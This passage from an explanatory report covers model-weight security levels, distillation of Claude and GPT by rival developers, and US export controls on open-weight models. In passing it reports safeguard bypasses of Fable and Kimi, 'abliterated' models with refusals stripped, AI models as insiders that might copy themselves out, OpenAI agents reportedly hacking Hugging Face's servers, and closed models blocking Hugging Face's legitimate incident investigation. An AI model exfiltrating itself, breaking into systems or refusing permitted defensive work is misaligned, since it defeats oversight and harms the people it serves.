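| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort or looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, and monitoring of copies |
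| SL3 | Criminal groups and the company's own staff | Use of the weights only through software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and processors that keep the weights sealed during use |
| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | Storage on a network with no connection to the outside world |

SL3 also calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. An intruder has to get through every layer, so extra layers reduce the risk, just as extra holders increase it. If each layer fails one time in ten and the layers are independent, two fail together one time in 100, and four one time in 10,000. If the same administrator's password opens all four, they work as a single layer.

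Limits on outgoing data can slow the theft of a model because its weights are so large. If a system can send out only 1 gigabyte a day, copying out the full version of Large 4 would take almost six years, and a 4-bit version would take about 17 months. A gigabyte can carry roughly 250 million tokens of text, which may be plenty for a developer's own staff but far too little for a popular public service. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful and easy to combine with normal work, while others thought they would do little to stop theft and would seriously disrupt legitimate use.

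The experts mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but differed more on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. RAND therefore offered its lists as rough benchmarks that don't guarantee a result. It also said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

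### How close developers have come

In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving firmly into SL3, though a few might have started on SL4 and others were much further behind. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3. It noted that Anthropic had adopted some measures close to SL4, including a list of approved programs that staff can run and limits on outgoing data. But Anthropic enforced the limits on outgoing data through its network, and SL4 calls for limits built into the hardware.

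Both judgements suggest some progress, but neither is an audit. Thiergart described her figures as her own estimate, and companies don't publish enough about their security for outsiders to check it. A later RAND report describes ways to change this, such as government-enforced standards or certification by an industry body.

Thiergart also helps lead a task force that wants to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Under the draft, the weights stay in special enclaves, each inside a single building. Staff must test and sign all code before it runs there, and transfers over the data limit must go on an encrypted drive. The draft leaves some problems open, including whether private companies can vet their staff well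 enough without government help. It treats AI models as possible insiders that might try to copy themselves out, but doesn't yet include measures specific to that risk.

Protecting the weights this way wouldn't necessarily protect the knowledge of how to train them. Another RAND report says this knowledge is much harder to contain because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. An engineer can't memorise a trillion parameters but may be able to remember a new training method.

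SL5 would also limit what a developer could do with its model. The draft standard allows no connection between the protected network and the outside, but hosted access depends on one. In 2025, Thiergart listed as an open question whether developers could still serve a model's answers at all under SL5. The standard is meant mainly for companies whose most valuable models do research internally.

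## Copying a model's abilities from its answers

A developer that sells hosted access keeps its model's weights but sends out the model's answers, and each answer is a nonrival good. The customer can use an answer, keep it, publish it and train another model on it. With enough answers, a rival can teach its own model to do much of what the original does without getting the weights. AI developers call this distillation, with the original model as the teacher and the rival's model as the student.

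### How distillation works

The term first had a narrower meaning. In a 2015 paper, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a student to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to all the possible answers, and not only its top choice. For a language model, the possible answers are the tokens that might come next. If the teacher gives token i the probability pᵢ and the student gives it qᵢ, training adjusts the student to reduce

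−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ,

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives "Canberra" a probability of 90% and "Sydney" 6%. From this one example, the student learns the right answer and the most plausible mistake. A customer with hosted access would normally see only "Canberra", and would have to ask the same question more than 500 times to estimate the 6% to within about one percentage point. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the original method doesn't work through hosted access, because developers don't show customers the probabilities it needs.

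Rivals therefore train on the teacher's text instead, usually in five steps:

1. The developer starts with a student that it has already trained on a very large amount of ordinary text.
2. It collects tasks of the kind it wants the student to learn and gets the teacher's answers to them.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running code to see whether it works.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, which is called supervised fine-tuning.
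5. It often continues with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks itself and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The teacher can help by writing tasks or grading attempts.

Developers regularly do this with their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. A smaller model trained this way can even outperform a larger one. Lambert recalls a period when Anthropic's mid-sized model, Sonnet, was better than its largest, Opus, mainly because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from unreleased versions of Opus.

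### What the student learns and what it still needs

Distillation works much better for some abilities than for others. Lambert says in Interconnects that it can bring large gains in areas where a developer has no training process of its own. But researchers have found that a particular teacher model's answers can unexpectedly make a student model worse, so a developer has to experiment to find out what helps.

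The most valuable training text is often the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Developers of closed models usually hide this reasoning or show customers only a summary. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described an internal study of how much the full reasoning adds. OpenAI trained several student models, all starting from the same pretrained model. Some learned from the teacher's final answers, summaries of its reasoning and a record of its tool use, which is what customers normally see. Others also got the exact reasoning. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* that students with the full reasoning usually gained more skill in cybersecurity.

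Hiding the reasoning therefore makes answers less useful to a rival, but the rival can still learn from them. OpenAI warns that training on harmless answers about coding and defence may give a student model skills that help with cyberattacks.

Training a student on the teacher's answers doesn't copy the teacher's safeguards. Some of those safeguards are separate programs on the host's servers, and others are people who investigate accounts. A student could learn to refuse harmful requests if it were trained on the teacher's refusals, but a rival that wants useful answers has little reason to collect refusals.

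The rival also needs plenty of computing power to train the student on ordinary text first, and more for reinforcement learning. Most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into producing attempts at tasks, and Lambert stresses that the student has to produce these itself. But the teacher's answers come from someone else's processors, so Lambert describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power for companies that can't get enough chips.

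A model's answers can be cheap to buy. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting answers from its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its response). Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, or roughly 150 to 400 billion in total. At $25 per million tokens, the price of output from Claude Opus 4.8, those tokens would cost between $3.75 million and $10 million. That is a few per cent of what a frontier model costs to train, and it would buy a very large training set, since the Olmo 3 team used only about 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning.

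A rival that distils a model still has to pay to produce a first copy of its own, but it pays less than it would without an existing model to learn from. Stealing the model's weights would let it avoid almost all of the first-copy cost.

### Selling answers to a competitor

A developer that sells hosted access to a model avoids Arrow's information paradox for the model's weights but not for its answers. Once a customer has an answer, the developer can't control what the customer does with it or charge for a second use.

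At $25 per million tokens, a 10,000-token answer costs 25 cents. Suppose that answer is worth $1 to a programmer, while a rival developer could save $50 million on research by buying 16 million such answers, or about $3 per answer. The seller would like to charge the rival more, as journal publishers did with libraries, but it can't easily tell who is buying. If it charged everyone $3, programmers would stop buying.

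Developers therefore sell answers at ordinary prices and ban customers from using them to train competing models, although courts may not enforce such bans. Even if every customer obeyed the ban, some would publish the model's answers, and a rival could collect these from the web without an account.

Another option is to sell the answer and hold back the reasoning, much as an inventor in Anton and Yao's model reveals part of an idea and keeps the rest. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to see when an automated process is going wrong. Without them, customers may notice the problem only after it has done damage.

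### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of Anthropic's models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within a day.

In September Anthropic followed with *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covered December 2025 to August 2026. The company now accused seven Chinese developers, including Alibaba and Xiaomi, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The figure for DeepSeek in July comes from Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

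| Company accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude, as counted by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12 million |

The two summer campaigns add up to more than 163 million exchanges, about ten times the February total. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' conversations to Claude. Exame reports that Moonshot's customers then saw Claude's answers while believing they were using Kimi.

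These counts come from Anthropic's own records, so outsiders can't check them. Anthropic says it identified the companies from technical details of their requests, and that in some cases other firms had seen the same actors. A count of exchanges doesn't show how many answers a company used for training, partly because developers' employees also use Claude to write software, as three US agencies say MiniMax's employees did.

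The National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published their own accusations on 8 September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and another Chinese developer, StepFun. The agencies say the companies have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and judge that the Chinese government probably knew.

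The advisory provides some support for Anthropic's accusations, but parts of it are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out, so DeepSeek could have used it only for later versions. The list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download.

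OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a separate campaign that began in early July 2026 and aimed to extract hidden reasoning. The people behind it got the text by using the model, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases. Stronger protection for the weights therefore wouldn't have stopped them.

### What the defences achieved

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic said in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* that, according to early evidence, new methods had reduced the data distillers were collecting by about 90 to 99%. *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, specifies that this figure refers to reasoning tokens.

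A rival that had been collecting 100 billion tokens of reasoning would still get 10 billion after a 90% cut, which is half the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. After a 99% cut, it would get 1 billion.

KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that Anthropic measured this 90 to 99% reduction in attacks itself, without an independent audit, and only on its own platform. Rivals may have moved to other developers' models. A company can count only the extraction it detects, so the figure would also leave out any tokens a rival extracted with a method that Anthropic's software missed.

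The defences cost Anthropic money. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. At $25 per million output tokens, each trillion would be worth $25 million if it were all output.

Anthropic's filter burdens some honest customers. The company says the filter wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests, but on a service with 10 million legitimate requests a day, that could still mean up to 10,000 mistakes daily. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some of the requests it blocks. This discourages repeated attempts, but customers could pay for requests blocked by mistake.

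Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the three agencies recommended going further, advising that developers could send suspected distillers to a less capable model without telling them. A wrongly suspected customer would then pay full price for worse answers and might never find out, because people often ask a model questions whose answers they can't check. If developers did this widely, honest customers would have less reason to trust what they were buying.

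OpenAI tested its new defences by having automated attackers try to extract hidden reasoning. IT之家 reports that the attackers' success rate fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra for reasoning from an earlier request, and from 22.9% to 0.9% for reasoning from the current request. OpenAI designed and ran the tests itself, so the results may not hold against rivals who use other methods. Rivals can also still train on the visible answers, which OpenAI has to send to its customers.

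### China's reply and the labs' own training data

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the agencies' accusations on 9 September as groundless and without legal basis. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique, and accused the United States of double standards because American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. In the longer text in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, the ministry also objected to security agencies defending private companies' interests and to American developers' rules about which countries they serve.

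Anthropic and the US agencies agree that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object to doing it without permission. Most large Chinese open-weight models are licensed for free use, while Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China and forbids customers to train competitors on its answers. This difference weakens the ministry's comparison, although the comparison does show that developers in both countries learn from each other's models.

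The American companies face a harder question about how they got their own training data. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* notes that Anthropic defended training on copyrighted material in court and won a ruling that this was fair use. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated authors' works.

If a company that buys a book may train on it without the author's permission, a rival could argue that it may also train on answers it has paid for. Anthropic can reply that its customers agreed not to do this, whereas someone who buys a book makes no such promise. It can also reply that a distilled model competes directly with the model whose answers it was trained on. Authors make a similar complaint about models trained on their books, so this reply is harder for Anthropic to rely on.

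### How much of rivals' progress comes from distillation

The US agencies call distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy. They also say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek got through distillation. An article in Just Security similarly argues that China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone". DeepSeek's figure may fairly state the cost of one training run, but it doesn't show what the model would have cost to develop without another model's answers to train on.

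Lambert is more doubtful. He wrote in February that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much and probably came from a small team. He thought MiniMax and Moonshot had collected enough to improve their models meaningfully, but he still wouldn't call distillation a crucial factor in what Chinese developers can do after pretraining. In his view, these developers also have excellent reinforcement learning systems, which they couldn't have got from Claude's answers.

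The September figures weaken Lambert's argument about volume. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total about 1.5 trillion tokens, or 75 times Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. The figures don't affect his point about reinforcement learning.

The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic supports limits on chip exports to China and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them, because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. If Chinese companies had caught up mainly through their own research, the limits would look less effective.

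Rivals can also catch up in ways that have nothing to do with a model's answers.

| Route | What the rival gets | What it still has to pay for | What the leading developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Examples of what the leading model does | A student model and reinforcement learning | Restrict accounts and hide the reasoning |
| Independent rediscovery | At most, the knowledge that something is possible | All of the research and training | Very little, unless it has a patent |
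| Hiring the leader's staff | Methods, and knowledge of what failed | Data and training | Sue if they take trade secrets |

Outsiders can't easily tell these routes apart, because rivals can combine them. A former employee may know which tasks are worth distilling, and a rival that has rediscovered a training method may use a teacher model's answers to save time. The new defences could roughly test how much distillation matters. If it is the core of Chinese development, Chinese models should fall further behind once American developers cut it off. An unchanged gap would suggest that the other routes matter more, but it wouldn't settle the question quickly, because for some time rivals could use answers they had already collected or get more chips of their own.

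### What a four-month lead is worth

Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months. Distillation is just one of the ways open models catch up, so stopping it would lengthen the lag only by as much as distillation had shortened it.

Suppose a closed model costs $300 million to train and earns an extra $100 million a month until an open model catches up. A four-month lead brings in an extra $400 million, which is enough to cover the cost of training, but a two-month lead doesn't bring in enough. If the developer releases a new model every six months and rivals always catch up in four, it is ahead two-thirds of the time. To stay ahead constantly, it has to release a model every four months and spend another $300 million each time.

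On these figures, each extra month of lead is worth $100 million, so turning away suspicious traffic that brings in tens of millions of dollars could easily be worthwhile. The loss after rivals catch up is probably less than $100 million a month, since many customers also pay for service and reliability.

A delay can also benefit people who never buy the model. Suppose a closed model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders use it to fix 20% of the remaining flaws each month. Once an open model is just as good, anyone can use it to find the rest.

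| Lead over open models | Extra income for the developer | Flaws still open when the lead ends |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $200 million | 640 |
| 4 months | $400 million | 410 |
| 8 months | $800 million | 168 |

The delay is much less useful if defenders can't fix anything in that time. If an open model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, four months might be too short to prepare a vaccine or any other defence.

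The average lag can also be a poor guide to the lag in a particular ability. Lambert thinks Chinese developers' approach to benchmarks makes their models look somewhat closer to the leaders than they are, so the gap in everyday work may be longer than four months. The gap may be shorter for some dangerous abilities. Anthropic says Zhipu distilled cyber abilities from leading American models while developing GLM-5.3, and The Tribune reports that a US government centre judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in that field so far. Banning accounts cannot remove those abilities from GLM-5.3, because its weights are public.

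A developer can prevent distillation completely only by not selling a model's answers, for example by keeping its best model for its own staff. Offering the model only inside the developer's own products would make large-scale collection of answers harder but not impossible. Lambert doubts that any leading developer will soon stop selling direct access to its models, because so much of the business depends on those sales.

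## Government restrictions on who may hold model weights

A developer can limit access to its own model but can't stop other developers from publishing theirs. Governments can require a licence before anyone sends weights abroad, order a company to switch a model off, or punish people who use a model after it is public. If a government acts later, more people will already have a copy.

The table lists the main American measures and proposals, as they stood in early December 2026.

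| When it acts | Measure | Whom it binds | What copying undoes | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Export licence for closed weights | The developer and others who hold the file | All of it, once the file is public | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| Before release | Government testing | The developer | Any later change of mind about an open model | In use, on unpublished terms |
| During hosted access | Order to stop access | The developer | Nothing, unless someone else has the weights | Used in June 2026 and lifted 18 days later |
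| After publication | Ban on government purchases | Agencies and their suppliers | Part of it, because renamed copies are hard to recognise | Mostly proposals |
| After publication | Duty to disclose use of Chinese models | Companies that use them | Part of it, for the same reason | Under discussion |
| After publication | Sanctions for distillation | The foreign developer and its business partners | Most of it, because public copies stay available | Threatened |

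### Export licences for closed weights

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published a rule on exports of advanced chips and the weights of certain closed models. *The Open Weight Paradox* explains that the rule put these weights in a new export category, 4E091, and excluded any model whose weights were public. The category covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer would have needed a licence to send such a model's weights to many countries, even to servers it rented there.

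The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. Companies would probably have complied, because the rule covered only a few of them and they had a lot to lose. It could also have reduced the risk of leaks by keeping weights out of poorly protected foreign data centres, but anyone who stole the weights would have ignored its licensing requirement.

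Because the rule excluded public weights, a developer would have needed permission to send a model to a single partner abroad but could have posted an equally capable one online for everyone, including the governments the rule was meant to keep out. There is little point in controlling weights that anyone can already download, but the exclusion also left developers free to publish new ones.

### Testing before release

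A government can instead examine a model before the developer releases it. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the resulting arrangement as a de facto licensing system. In mid-October the government still hadn't published its framework for reviewing models, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

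Testing before release is more demanding for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. Suppose testers find that a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests. A host can add filters to catch the rest, but if the weights are public, one person can remove the refusals and share the modified model. Toh and Jain therefore argue that an open release should be judged by whether its safeguards survive deliberate retraining. They also point out that testing the original model doesn't show how later versions will behave.

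Toh and Jain propose sorting AI systems into three tiers. Anyone could download a model meant for teaching. Models for research and business would have tighter conditions the more capable they were. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable models, and they would not receive the weights. A model's tier would depend on its abilities, how independently it acts, the field it is used in, and its purpose and safety record. If these factors pointed to different tiers, the highest would apply. They would prefer an independent body to make these decisions.

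The tiers would need constant revision, because an ability that only one company has today may be common in a year. They would also need agreement between countries, because an American regulator can stop American companies from publishing a model but not Moonshot, which publishes from China.

### The order that switched off Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). US export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, called a deemed export, so the directive covered foreigners living in America and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

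The directive arrived at 5:21 pm, and Kahn (2026) reports that Anthropic switched the models off late that evening. It had no way to check every user's nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. Even a good check might not have been enough. If a service had 50 million foreign users, a check that was right 99.9% of the time would still let in 50,000 of them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need ways to establish their users' nationality.

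The government was worried about a method Amazon researchers had found for bypassing Fable's safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, the method could make the model find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a clear legal process for doing so. It warned that applying the government's standard to every developer would stop almost all new releases.

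The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to selected government organisations, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

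In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* says the filter blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Researchers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the safeguards before the controls ended. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the problem small, but one filter was enough to settle the matter, which fits its account. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

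The order was extremely effective at stopping people from using the model. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access, and a letter to one company cut them all off within hours, without the government having to find any of them. The government couldn't take back answers that customers had already saved, but those customers had no copy of the model to keep using.

That success also makes hosted models less attractive to buyers. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggests that companies may need open models they can own, because access to a hosted one can end suddenly. If governments use this power often, more companies will want copies that no government can switch off.

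### Why the same order would not stop Kimi K3

Moonshot has published the weights of Kimi K3, which take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter. A 1-gigabit-per-second connection could deliver about 139 copies in 18 days, the length of the restrictions on Fable.

| | Fable 5, hosted by its developer | Kimi K3, already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Who can switch it off | Anthropic, for every user | Each holder, for his own copy |
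| What an order to the developer achieves | Access ends everywhere | Moonshot's own service stops, and other copies keep working |
| Whom a new safety filter protects against | All users, as soon as Anthropic installs it | Only users of hosts that choose to install it |
| What happens if the developer closes | The service ends | Nothing changes for people with a copy |

K3's size makes it easier to control than a small model. Few people have the servers to run it, so most depend on a host, and a government can give orders to hosts within its borders. Lawfare mentions the idea of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. A large American cloud company would probably then stop offering K3 rather than risk a lawsuit. Foreign hosts and companies with enough chips of their own could still run it, which is why governments also control chips.

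### The exemption for published information

US export rules generally don't cover technology that is already public, such as a design in a journal or on an open website. This exemption lets scientists publish and teach without a licence. It also means that export controls on model weights are strongest while a few companies hold the file, and mostly stop applying when the developer publishes it. For example, an American who sends K3 to a friend abroad is sending a file that the friend could already download.

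Officials could narrow the exemption for future models. Just Security warns that developers would then have to check the identity of everyone who wanted a copy, which would end open access but do little to prevent misuse inside the United States. The checks would also control only the first download, because anyone who passed could share the file with someone who would fail.

U.S. export controls do little to restrict Chinese models, because those models enter the United States from abroad. China's government is better placed to restrict them. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China say that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. That could keep the next version of Kimi inside China, but it would not affect existing copies of K3.

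Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. The evidence so far supports this. A government can watch the few companies that hold closed weights, make the chips or run the largest servers, but it can't watch everyone with a disk large enough to store a model's weights.

### Bans on government purchases

A government can always decide what it buys. The Department of Homeland Security has excluded DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems, and several proposals would go further.

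The China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), introduced on 1 October 2026, would stop federal agencies from buying or using models from "foreign entities of concern". It would also cover software built on such models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The White House budget office would have 60 days to write the detailed rules. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill has a similar ban for the Defense Department. Its section 1651 names ten Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

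The House committees' November report calls for a ban on Chinese AI models across federal systems and contracts. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the committees also want to keep the models out of sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, such as power networks, and stop agencies from spending cybersecurity grants on them. The committees' investigation did not establish that the models had caused a cyberattack or data leak at any of the three companies it examined.

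The committees compare these models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment from American telephone networks. A model is harder to find than a radio on a mast, because a company can rename it, retrain it and build it into another product. The company's customers may not know which model they are using.

The Senate draft tries to deal with this by including derivative models, meaning those that derive substantially from a banned one. Some cases would be easy and others very hard:

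- A company retrains Alibaba's Qwen on its own documents and sells it under a new name. The ban would cover this, and an expert with access to the weights could probably recognise Qwen.
- A second company merges Qwen with an American model. The ban mentions merging, but people could argue about how much of Qwen makes the result "substantially" derived from it.
- A third company trains its own model on Qwen's answers. The ban also covers distillation, but the two models have no weights in common, so only the company's records may show where its training data came from.

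For this reason the committees want suppliers to provide an AI "bill of materials", a list of the models and other components inside a product. The list works well if suppliers are honest. Suppliers that lie risk losing their government contracts, which is a strong deterrent for companies that depend on them. Even the government has trouble keeping track of the models in its products. Reuters reported in The Straits Times that a US government website used an Alibaba model to let people search proposed regulations.

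A purchasing ban doesn't stop private companies from holding the weights. Zhou still expects a wider effect, since companies that sell to the government may use fewer Chinese models. Maintaining separate versions of a product for federal agencies and everyone else would be expensive.

### Disclosure and sanctions

In November 2026 Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. A company like Airbnb would have to post the information on its website. Officials hoped to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them, but Reuters couldn't establish whether the plan had much support.

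Disclosure would put pressure on companies that care about their reputation. Travellers may or may not mind that Airbnb's assistant runs on Qwen. Disclosure would be less effective against a small firm with no public profile, and the government would still need a way to detect companies that did not disclose.

Sanctions would punish the developers themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could sanction Chinese companies if it found they had stolen intellectual property through distillation. Representative Bill Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) would punish foreign companies that extract abilities from American models, according to PixelMind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models*. The administration hadn't yet punished any Chinese AI company over distillation when Reuters reported on the disclosure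 plan.

Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what foreign companies can buy from American suppliers. The listing didn't stop Zhipu from publishing GLM-5.3 or Americans from downloading it.

Stronger sanctions could ban payments to a developer. That would hurt Moonshot, which sells hosted access, but it would make little difference to companies like Airbnb and DoorDash, which use free weights without paying anyone in China for them.

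The threat could still discourage future distillation, because a developer with customers abroad could lose income. But the government would have to prove who was behind the fraudulent accounts. Zhou reports that David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, suggested that companies' own defences might make government action less urgent.

### The position in December 2026

According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Congress was still negotiating the defence bill on 1 December. House leaders of both parties supported adding limits on chip exports, but it was less clear whether the final version would keep the Senate's ban on Chinese models.

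Any other bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both chambers in November, and their leaders have promised to investigate AI companies and chip sales to China. The outside group Leadership Now Project wants a law that lets the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Such a law could provide the legal process that Anthropic said was missing in June, but for open-weight models it would help only if officials acted before publication.

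### The case for keeping weights open

Industry opposition to restrictions grew quickly in the summer of 2026. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that in July more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter asking policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Lawfare counts over 230 signatories besides Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, perhaps because others signed later. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, also urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that companies in many industries benefit from them, partly through lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

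Several of these companies sell chips or computing to people who run open models, so a ban would cost them money. Their best argument doesn't depend on that interest. The letter accepts that open models carry "real and distinct risks" but points out that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to find and fix weaknesses.

Someone who holds a model's weights can decide what the model may do, which matters a lot in an emergency. A break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 provides some support for this. After OpenAI's agents hacked into the company's servers, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead.

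However, the case shows only that defenders need some capable model without strict filters. A closed developer could give trusted defenders a less restricted version, much as Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to selected government organisations. That would help large, well-known companies more than a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software, because somebody has to decide whom to trust. Open weights help every defender, but they also help attackers, and which side gains more depends on whether defenders can fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them.

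### The case for withholding the most capable models

Anthropic didn't sign the letter. A few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply disputing the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. He wrote that "it seems at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true". Anthropic would also benefit from weaker competition, but there is evidence for his doubt.

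CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", meaning that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse. Many are probably versions of the same few models, so the number is weak evidence of how many people use them. Still, their availability means that an ordinary user rarely has to remove the safeguards himself. The House committees put the cost of stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars, which only one person has to pay.

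Closed models have weaknesses, as open-weight models do. The security company Mindgard spent a week getting around the safeguards of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6, and Amazon's researchers got around those of Anthropic's closed model, Fable. Anthropic could then add a filter for every Fable user, which Moonshot couldn't do for Kimi.

A mistake about an open model therefore costs more than the same mistake about a hosted one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that its new model is safe to publish, in which case open weights would bring the public $1 billion in benefits, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case publication would cause $5 billion in harm.

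| Choice | If the model is safe | If it is dangerous | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | +$1 billion | −$5 billion | +$0.4 billion |
| Host it for six months, then publish if it is safe | +$0.9 billion | $0 | +$0.81 billion |

With these numbers, waiting is worth twice as much as publishing at once, even though the delay costs a tenth of the benefit. If six months of hosting revealed the danger only half the time, waiting would still be worth $0.56 billion. A smaller risk or larger benefits could change the answer. For example, a model that could cause only $500 million in harm would be better published at once (+$0.85 billion).

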